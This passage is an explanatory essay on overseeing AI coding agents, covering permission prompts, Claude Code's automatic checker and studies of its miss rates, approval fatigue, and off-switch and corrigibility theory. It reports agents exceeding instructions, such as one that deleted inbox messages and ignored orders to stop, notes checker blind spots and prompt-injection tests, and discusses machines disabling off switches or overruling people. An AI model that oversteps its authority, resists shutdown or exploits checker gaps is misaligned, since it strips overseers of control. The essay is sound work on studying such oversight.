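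Problems arise when the agent does more than the user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. In October 2026, OpenAI also described cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as broader permission than anyone had given.

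Telling an agent to ask before acting does not reliably make it ask. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who instructed an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and did not stop when she told it to. A permission prompt is stronger than such an instruction because the program around the model blocks the action until the user answers.

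### Who approves what

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that in 2025 Claude Code needed approval to run commands, edit files or read files outside the folder where it started. This is management by consent, and users who tire of it have several alternatives, each of which gives the decision to someone or something else.

| Arrangement | Who decides on an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
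| Permission prompt | The user, each time | The user may stop reading. |
| Allow-rule | The user, once, for a whole class of commands | The class may be wider than the user realises. |
| Sandbox, an isolated area in which the agent works | The agent, within limits that somebody set beforehand | Tasks that need the network or other machines do not fit inside. |
| Bypass mode | The agent | Nothing holds back a mistake. |
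| Automatic checker | A second model | The checker may misjudge what the user wanted. |

Allow-rules can be much broader than they look. A user tired of approving small scripts may permit every command that starts with "python". But a program written in the Python language can delete files or send them to a stranger, so this rule permits practically anything.

Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic checker, ignores the broadest of these rules. It lets the agent read and search files freely. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder, because users can normally review and undo those edits with version control, which keeps earlier versions. Most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), go to the checker. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the case before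 deciding. When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over the decisions again.

The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files the agent has opened. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the checker to a bad decision, and the file contents so that instructions in a malicious file could not reach it. This is a sensible precaution against control of premises, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such protection. However, without this information, the checker often cannot tell whether the agent found a job's name in a list or made it up.

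By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### How often users refuse

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a careful reader would also approve nearly all the commands if nearly all of them were harmless.

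Claude can outline a plan for the user to review before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of permission prompts. They evidently read the plans, but they may reject one because they prefer another approach, so the 39% rate does not show that they would notice a dangerous step.

Users' settings are stronger evidence that they find the prompts a nuisance. By June 2026, 62% had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The prompts therefore protect fewer people than their design suggests. Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval leaves out the option of having no check, which many users had already chosen.

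### The trial with 1,053 testers

To measure whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was about.

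The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had refused.

By these figures, requiring approval from both a person and the checker would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the checker alone, and 110 would still have got through. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a person and a checker will cover for each other's mistakes.

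Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. This decline in attention as prompts repeat is called approval fatigue. Part of the decline may instead reflect which testers reached the later prompts, since those who approve without reading get through more of them. Fatigue cannot be the main reason for the poor result, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in the session. They may not have expected danger, may not have understood the command, or may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts in their ordinary work.

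The testers also had little to lose because the code was not theirs. A programmer might look harder at a command aimed at their own company's database. Anthropic designed the study, sells the product and benefits if users accept the new default. The commands were "clearly dangerous", which may favour a checker that looks for recognisable kinds of harm. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that more careful testers would probably narrow it but not close it.

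Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These percentages depend on which sessions the system flags. For example, if both modes had the same number of sessions and ten seriously harmful ones each, but the system flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% although neither mode was safer. Auto mode was also optional at the time, so the people using it may have differed in their work or their caution.

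The company also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models in bypass mode, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves, and the test provides little evidence about the checker. In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts do not keep people safe but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any checker could stop an agent from following ordinary-looking installation instructions that fetch a malicious package.

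### Ten dangerous commands in ten thousand

The rarity of dangerous commands affects a human reviewer much more than a checker. The table assumes that 10 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous. It applies the trial's detection rates to people but uses less favorable figures for the checker, taken from Anthropic's earlier tests. In those tests, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

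| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped | Harmless commands wrongly blocked | Harmless prompts a person must read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person early in a session | 1.7 | Unknown | 9,990 |
| Person at the trial's average | 1.4 | Unknown | 9,990 |
| Person after 50 or more prompts | 0.5 | Unknown | 9,990 |
| Checker alone | 8.3 | 40 | 0 |
| Checker, with a person reviewing what it blocks | 8.3 at most | 40 at most | 40 |

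Reading all 10,000 prompts carefully, at one minute each, would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks. A reader who made no mistakes would still approve 99.9% of them, and it is hard to stay suspicious when only one prompt in a thousand justifies it. The Patriot crews faced a similar imbalance.

The last row gives a person a better job. The reviewer would read about 48 prompts in under an hour, and because about one in six would be dangerous, they would have a reason to keep looking. But they would never see the 1.7 dangerous commands that the checker allowed. Claude Code normally reports a block to the agent instead of the user, so the user doesn't have to read even these prompts, but a user who is not watching may not learn that the agent attempted something dangerous.

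The result depends heavily on the rate of false blocks, which Anthropic measured on its own employees' work. In an independent test described below, the checker blocked about 12% of legitimate actions in a set of banking and messaging tasks. At that rate it would wrongly block about 1,200 of the 9,990 harmless commands, and a person reviewing the blocks would again have to search for a few dangerous commands among many harmless ones.

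### Independent tests of the checkers

Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates than Anthropic did. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact targets or the acceptable risk was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. One large reason was that the agent could do damage by editing project files, and the checker never examines those edits.

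Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks to test the checkers of three products. Claude Code's approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. Claude Code's checker blocked the other 46%, but it also blocked 37% of the actions within the user's authority, so it did barely better than blocking at random. These percentages are rough, because Claude Code's checker was tested on only 24 actions that went beyond the user's authority. It was also inconsistent, missing 13, 10 and 16 of those 24 on three occasions.

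Most of these errors occurred because no reader of the conversation could have known for certain what rule the action would break. Of the 143 actions that went too far in the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experimental files for a range of job tickets, without saying whose files. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own, but the agent proposed deleting a colleague's, and the checker approved. Using a stronger model as the checker did not reliably help. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, which the product treats as a block.

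Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, such as only a certain person's files in a certain project. With these sentences, the checkers missed between 8% and 26% of those 132 actions, down from between 67% and 92%, and also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the sentences included, they proposed no actions beyond the limits in 384 runs. The sentences came from the benchmark's answers, so the benefit would probably be smaller for real users, who may not think of every limit beforehand.

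This helps explain why one checker caught 89% of dangerous commands in one study and fewer than half in another. A stranger can recognise that a command sending passwords to an outside server is dangerous. Whether deleting a particular set of files is wrong depends on what the user wanted, which the user knows better than the checker. Neither study tested people on the ambiguous actions, so it is unknown whether users would apply that knowledge when prompted. An agent could also ask when a request is unclear, and the off-switch game is a formal model of when asking is worthwhile.

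### Experienced users and their interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives a more hopeful picture of users. It covered millions of interactions with the company's agents and was published when manual approval was still the default. New users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News.

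One interpretation is that experienced users move from management by consent to management by exception, meaning that they stop approving each step and instead watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. An interruption is initiative in the strict sense, because the user acts without being prompted. A user who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less.

There are more ordinary explanations, too. Somebody who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, and so has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may set harder tasks, on which agents go wrong more often. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have worked this way from the start. Anthropic notes that some of the increase in automatic approval may come from users changing a default they never liked. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*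 emphasises how little interruptions rise, and even experienced users do not interrupt about ten turns in eleven. That could be the right number, though. Judging oversight would require knowing how many of the agent's mistakes users interrupted, which a count of interruptions does not show.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September. The most common reasons for interrupting an agent were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The higher interruption rate therefore probably does reflect active supervision, but mainly of whether the agent is doing the right work.

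Harmful actions may also be hard to spot. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, sorted the failures described in 163,487 Reddit posts into 23 types and showed examples to 73 experienced agent users. The types that participants rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. If the participants are right, interruptions mostly catch the less serious failures.

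### What developers report about their own habits

Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes may still approve its actions without checking them closely. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 105 respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code would not make up for this, because an agent can read a password or delete a database without leaving a trace in the finished code.

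Among respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly. Warning users about incidents is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them more careful.

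According to the answers, developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve several kinds of sensitive action without scrutiny. These developers may be more careful people, or having something concrete to check may help.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful checking defeats the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

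Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own behaviour, and probably overstate how careful they are, because people who approve prompts by habit can't easily know what they have missed. Nearly half of the people in Salerno and colleagues' survey considered themselves careful readers, but fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers, a different group doing different work, refused the dangerous command.

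The surveys also suggest that supervision is tiring even for those who benefit from agents. In the larger one, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least half of the ten listed supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. Understanding code they had not written was the most demanding task.

### The argument that agents wear out their overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's actions is correct and safe. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Since most are acceptable, the user falls back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over months, users who delegate the work also lose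 practice in the skills they need to judge it. Bainbridge described the same problem in plant operators as an irony of automation.

The paper adds a step that was absent from the plants Bainbridge described, which is that companies train and evaluate agents partly by how users respond to them. Suppose an agent can present either a long plan that admits its doubts or a short, confident one. A tired user approves the short plan sooner. If the company counts approvals as success, training will favour short, confident plans, which are harder to question, and the next user will have even less reason to stop and think.

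These claims do not have equal support. The trial's fall from 17% to 5% fits the claim that attention declines within a session. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is less settled, and the colonoscopy studies in medicine conflict. The training loop is a reasonable prediction, though the paper calls it only "potential". The study of disempowering conversations with Claude found little sign of a similar effect. It concerned personal advice rather than approvals, but it is a reason to test for the loop before assuming it exists.

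One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the work is under way. The difference is real, but the figures on plans suggest that people can give an agent's proposals proper attention when the proposals are few and substantial. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a tired user will not read them closely, and that a persuasive explanation can increase misplaced trust.

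The paper's remedies mostly aim to keep the person alert. Developers could have users record their own view before seeing the agent's, or group related actions for review. Employers could rotate staff, enforce breaks and have people regularly do the work without AI. They could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and give those who miss them a break or retraining. Anthropic's trial also planted errors, but for research. The paper acknowledges that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results against them.

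Anthropic and Mitchell et al. largely agree that people approve prompts without reading them, but disagree about what should change. The case for automatic checks is that it is not worth trying to restore people's attention to thousands of small decisions. An automatic checker applies the same standard to the first prompt and the five-hundredth, and leaves the user free to think about the plan and the result. The evidence favours automatic checks for recognisably dangerous commands.

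But a checker also leaves the user less involved. After three blocks in a row, it hands the hardest decision of the session to someone who may not have looked at the screen for an hour. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is prudent, but it relies on users staying good at a task they now do less often. Practice and well-prepared handovers therefore matter more with automatic checks, even if most prompts become unnecessary.

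### Plans, standing rules and risk

A user who approves a plan makes one substantial judgement instead of hundreds of small ones, and users reject plans often enough to show that they read them. The weakness is that the agent may depart from the plan. It may meet an error halfway through and improvise, and a user who approved "update the database" has not necessarily approved deleting the old one. The experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that the plan should also state what the agent may touch, so that the checker can hold it to those limits. The user still has to anticipate what could go wrong, as Wiener's factory owner has to think of the full warehouse in advance.

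Another approach is to match permissions to risk, so that the agent takes harmless actions freely and asks before serious ones. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they already checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. It seems natural to let people write rules for such requests once and have the software apply them.

Yan tested this with 113 people who were not software professionals. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action, and others had a model review the actions. The rest first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

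The people with standing rules did worst. They stopped about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with roughly 60% for people who had to approve each action and 54% for the automatic review. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the prompt appeared, and then they usually approved. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference for keeping the final say in a survey of 289 American adults, many of whom wanted agents to do much of the work while people kept oversight or final authority. Yan's result shows that people who have the final say may still approve excessive actions.

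It is not clear why people with rules approved more at the prompt, because the three groups differed in several ways and Yan compared the designs only as wholes. Setting the rules may have made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants with ordinary approval stopped about 60% of the excessive actions, compared with 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial. They saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third of these requested excessive actions. People may therefore review actions reasonably well when prompts are few and easy to understand and refusal is often the right answer.

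### Showing consequences and undoing them

Many prompts display a command without showing what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", a common command for removing temporary files. A separate file in the project determines what the command removes. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, and in another it deletes the program's source code and its entire history. The prompt is the same in both, so even an attentive expert could not tell from the command alone which would happen.

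The Caper system runs an agent's command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a snapshot of an isolated workspace, runs the command there and records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which network connections it attempted. A model then compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

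In one benchmark, harmful outcomes occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and at least 14.8% with each of six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode. In a second benchmark, which hid the harm inside tools with innocent names, the rates were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. Caper blocked only 1% of harmless versions of the same tasks. The first benchmark is the fairer comparison, because the researchers built the second themselves around the problem that Caper addresses. Caper's approver is also a model, and the results do not show whether a person would use the record equally well.

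Even an accurate description of one action can mislead if the harm comes from several actions combined. An agent might take two permitted actions, copying customer records into a report and later publishing the report. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions, so that the reviewer can see what the new action would complete.

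Rollback makes it less important to get every decision right beforehand. If a user can restore yesterday's files in a minute, the agent can edit freely and the user can review the whole result at once. Developers seem to want this. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked them what improvements they wanted and what would persuade them to grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible.

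Reviewing an agent's work afterwards helps only if the reviewer can tell that something went wrong. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test coding agents on ordinary research tasks, such as running an analysis or plotting a graph. The scientists examine the results and logs afterwards rather than watching the agents work. They have found tasks that appeared complete although the agent had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Someone who looked only at the finished graph would have accepted the work. These reviewers were experts whose job was to look for failures in well-defined tasks, so an ordinary user with a deadline will probably miss more.

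Some actions cannot be undone. A snapshot can restore a deleted file, but it cannot retrieve a password that the agent has sent to someone else, so Caper cuts off the network while it tries a command. Developers could let agents work freely on whatever a snapshot can restore, and reserve permission prompts for actions that affect anything outside the machine or destroy the only copy of something. Users would then see few enough prompts to read them, and each prompt could state what the action will do and what cannot be reversed.

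## The off-switch game, a model of when a machine should ask

A software agent that never asks before acting will sometimes do damage that a question could have prevented, but asking before every command soon wears out the person answering. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a rule for when to ask: the agent should ask when the answer is likely to improve the result enough to justify interrupting the person. Researchers applied this rule to office software in the 1990s and later used similar reasoning to study a machine that could stop people from switching it off.

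### Horvitz's threshold for acting

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and helped schedule meetings. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details. It chose the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

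Suppose the results have these values on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| LookOut does nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| LookOut asks | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Leave asking aside for now, and let p be the probability that the user wants an appointment. Acting has an expected utility of 1.0p + 0.6(1 − p), and doing nothing has 0.4p + 1.0(1 − p). Acting is better once p passes the threshold p* at which the two are equal:

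0.6p* = 0.4(1 − p*), so p* = 0.4 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.4

In general, if B is the benefit of acting when the user wants it and C is the harm of acting when the user does not, then

p* = C / (B + C)

LookOut should therefore act when p is above 40%. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else. If that lowers the unwanted window's value from 0.6 to 0.1, C rises to 0.9 and the threshold rises to 60%.

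Asking is slightly worse than the right action but much better than the wrong one, so it is the best choice in the middle of the range. With these values, LookOut should do nothing below about 17%, ask between 17% and 75%, and act above 75%. Users could change the values or set the two thresholds themselves.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of calculation to language-model agents, weighing the expected gain from a question against the effort it demands of the user. On tasks that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that an answer has no value as information if it doesn't change the machine's estimates, its authority to act, or the value of its later options. An agent therefore learns nothing from a permission prompt that the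 user is certain to approve, although it may still need the approval.

### Acting, waiting or switching off

Users could always close LookOut. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) considered a robot that could disable its own off switch. It might do so even without an instinct for self-preservation, because it cannot achieve its objective while switched off. They proposed making the robot's objective to benefit a person, while leaving it uncertain about what would benefit her.

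In the game, the robot is considering an action worth U to the person. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. It has three options:

- It can act without giving her a chance to stop it, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

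Suppose she is perfectly rational and allows the action only if U is at least 0. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which mathematicians write as max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages, written E:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the expected value of the better of the other two options, so waiting is never worse. If U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better, because the person stops the action when U is negative and allows it when U is positive.

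The robot benefits from keeping the switch only because the person's decision is informative, meaning she tends to use the switch when the action is bad. If lightning sometimes hit the switch at random instead, waiting to see whether it did would yield only a fraction of E[U], which cannot beat the better of acting and switching off.

### The value of an imperfect overseer

If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, acting at once yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1 on average. A perfect overseer allows the action only when it is good, so asking her first yields 0.7 × 10 = +7 on average.

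Now suppose she stops a share s of the bad actions and refuses a share r of the good ones, and that each question costs c in time and attention. Compared with acting at once, asking gains

6s − 7r − c

The 6 is the average loss she could prevent (0.3 × 20), and the 7 is the average gain she could block (0.7 × 10).

| Overseer | Bad actions stopped | Good actions refused | Value of asking, before its cost |
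|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | +7.0 |
| Misses most bad actions | 13.6% | 0% | +1.8 |
| Also refuses some good ones | 13.6% | 12% | just under +1.0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | +0.5 |

In Anthropic's trial of permission prompts, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. With an overseer who refuses at that rate, asking first adds only 0.8 to the value of acting at once, before subtracting the burden of the question. Asking is therefore better only if that burden is less than 0.8. If she also refuses more than about 12% of the good actions, asking is worse than acting even when the question imposes no burden.

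Sometimes the machine should do nothing instead of asking. If the bad outcome were worth −30, acting would yield −2 on average. Asking a perfect overseer would still yield +7, but asking the overseer who stops 13.6% of bad actions would yield about −0.8, which is worse than the 0 from doing nothing. Her approval would make the action look safe even though its expected value was still negative.

Asking is also less useful when bad actions are rare. If only one action in a thousand is bad, and the outcomes are again +10 and −20, the same overseer prevents an average loss of less than 0.003 per question. Refusing one good action in 3,000 would cancel that benefit. Routine questions about rare dangers therefore make sense only if the possible harm is very large or the overseer is much more reliable.

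### Human error and obedience

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew that people are not perfectly rational. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. To represent ordinary mistakes, they assumed that a person allows an action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone she is. If β is 10, she allows the +10 action 73% of the time and the −20 action 12% of the time, so asking her is worth about +4.4 in the example above.

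This formula describes someone who understands the stakes and occasionally makes a mistake. It does not fit Anthropic's testers, who approved 86% of the dangerous commands, because even a very error-prone person in this model allows a harmful action less than half the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the formula to cover any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises an earlier version of the game for treating an irrational person as someone trying to make herself worse off, and instead assumes that she reasons as well as her limited abilities allow.

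If people make mistakes, a machine might serve them better by sometimes disobeying. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers what a person wants from her orders and acts on that. If the person sometimes gives poor orders and the robot's model of her is correct, the second robot does better on average. For example, a car should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who turns on manual driving by accident.

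The second robot learns from the person without deferring to her. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that the off-switch game obscures this difference. A machine that defers does whatever the person decides, while one that only uses her answer as information can overrule it. A proof that information is valuable therefore does not guarantee that a machine will obey. Waymo's cars, for example, treat a remote assistant's advice as information they can overrule.

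### A wrong model of what people want

A robot that overrules people needs an accurate model of their preferences. Suppose a booking program considers only a hotel's price and its distance from a conference. Its user tells it to book a hotel that is more expensive and further away than another, because it has a step-free entrance. No matter how the program weighs price against distance, her order looks like a mistake, so it books the other hotel.

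In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out something the person cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than robots that followed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the fully obedient robots. The researchers recommend that a robot obey at first and check whether its model can explain the person's orders, and that it keep obeying if the model cannot. They conclude that for now robots should "err on the side of obedience".

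Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how one programming error can defeat the off switch. A robot can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that a sign error by its programmers makes the robot calculate the −50 outcome as +54. A robot with this error prefers the risky action whatever the person tells it. The result is a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases are worth at most 2 each, so the person loses on average whatever orders she gives.

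Adding an off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot still calculates that continuing is better. If the programmers make shutdown automatic, the person can order the safe action first and then switch off any robot that disobeys. This yields 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can avoid the situation where the switch works, the loss returns. Rewarding the robot for shutting down fails too, because a working robot would then switch itself off to get the reward.

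Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022) takes up Carey's criticism. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game, and a corrigible machine lets people correct or stop it. A commenter on the article replied that any method can fail if engineers implement it wrongly. That is true, but an off switch is for cases where everything else has failed. Carey would therefore rather rely on one small, verified shutdown module than on the correctness of the robot's entire model of human preferences. A coding agent's permission prompt follows the same principle.

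In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi makes deference a separate objective instead of deriving it from uncertainty. The machine ranks deferring to people first, followed by keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, limiting side effects and, last, doing its task. No gain on the task can justify disobedience. The ranking removes the need for a perfect model of human preferences, but engineers must still define deference correctly and make sure the machine follows the ranking.

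### When the machine has information that the person lacks

The original game assumes that the person understands the proposed action at least as well as the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues removed this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). In their main example, an assistant has obtained code to delete some files. The user can see whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant can see which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

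| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve only when the computer runs the new system, where running the code is worth +2 on average. The computer runs that system half the time, so the overall value is +1. The two do better if the assistant asks only about new-system code and runs old-system code without asking, because old-system code gains 3 when it matches the computer and loses only 1 when it does not. The average value is then +1.75, even though the assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational user.

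If the assistant could also tell her which code it had, she would approve only the two matching combinations. The value would rise to +2, and always asking would again be as good as any other policy. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine loses nothing by always deferring to a rational person who has all of its relevant information. Giving the person more, but not all, of that information never lowers the best result the pair can achieve, but it can mean that the machine should ask less often.

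*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) examines what a machine reveals by asking a question. In one example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast way to fetch an item from a high shelf, worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to give way. The robot's sensors have detected a bad bracket, but the operator cannot see their readings and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. To her, the plan is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she would approve it. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would not change her decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking and will probably bring down the stack.

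If the operator knew that the robot asked only when it had detected a hazard, she would treat the question as a warning and stop the robot. A coding agent that prompts before every command gives its user no such warning, because the prompt looks the same whether the command is routine or dangerous. Asking less often could make each question more informative if the agent can tell which commands are risky.

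*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies whether a machine and its human overseer can learn when to ask and when to check. At each step the machine either acts or asks, and the overseer either trusts it or examines the action. Both choices involve trade-offs. The paper proves that, under certain conditions on the rewards, if the machine gains by acting more independently, doing so cannot make the overseer worse off. It presents these conditions as specifications for designers to meet. Overman and Bayati also trained two language models to play the machine and the overseer in tasks such as granting access to a smart lock, and the models learned to concentrate questions and checks on risky steps. Because a model played the human, this does not show that busy people would learn the same habits.

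### Deference that fades with certainty

A machine gains less from asking as it becomes more certain of the answer. In the earlier example, a perfect overseer adds 6 when the chance of a bad outcome is 30%, but only 0.2 when it is 1%. Even a small risk of human error can then make asking worse than acting.

Neth describes a program deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a user called Alice. The booking might be worth anything from −10 to +90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if she always answers correctly. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, because she misspeaks, is misheard or deceives herself, the program does better to book without asking.

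Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call a more serious version of this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned all it can about people's preferences, it may have no further reason to let them stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might not even wait for people's decisions to learn from them. It might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

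If the machine has learned correctly, the person loses little when it doesn't ask. Alice probably does not want to answer questions about hotels that she is almost certain to like. The danger is that the machine's certainty may be unjustified. The comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a machine so convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream that, when the user asks for chocolate, it concludes the user is mistaken. A machine can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It might ask which colour they prefer, but it would have no reason to ask whether they want the paperclips.

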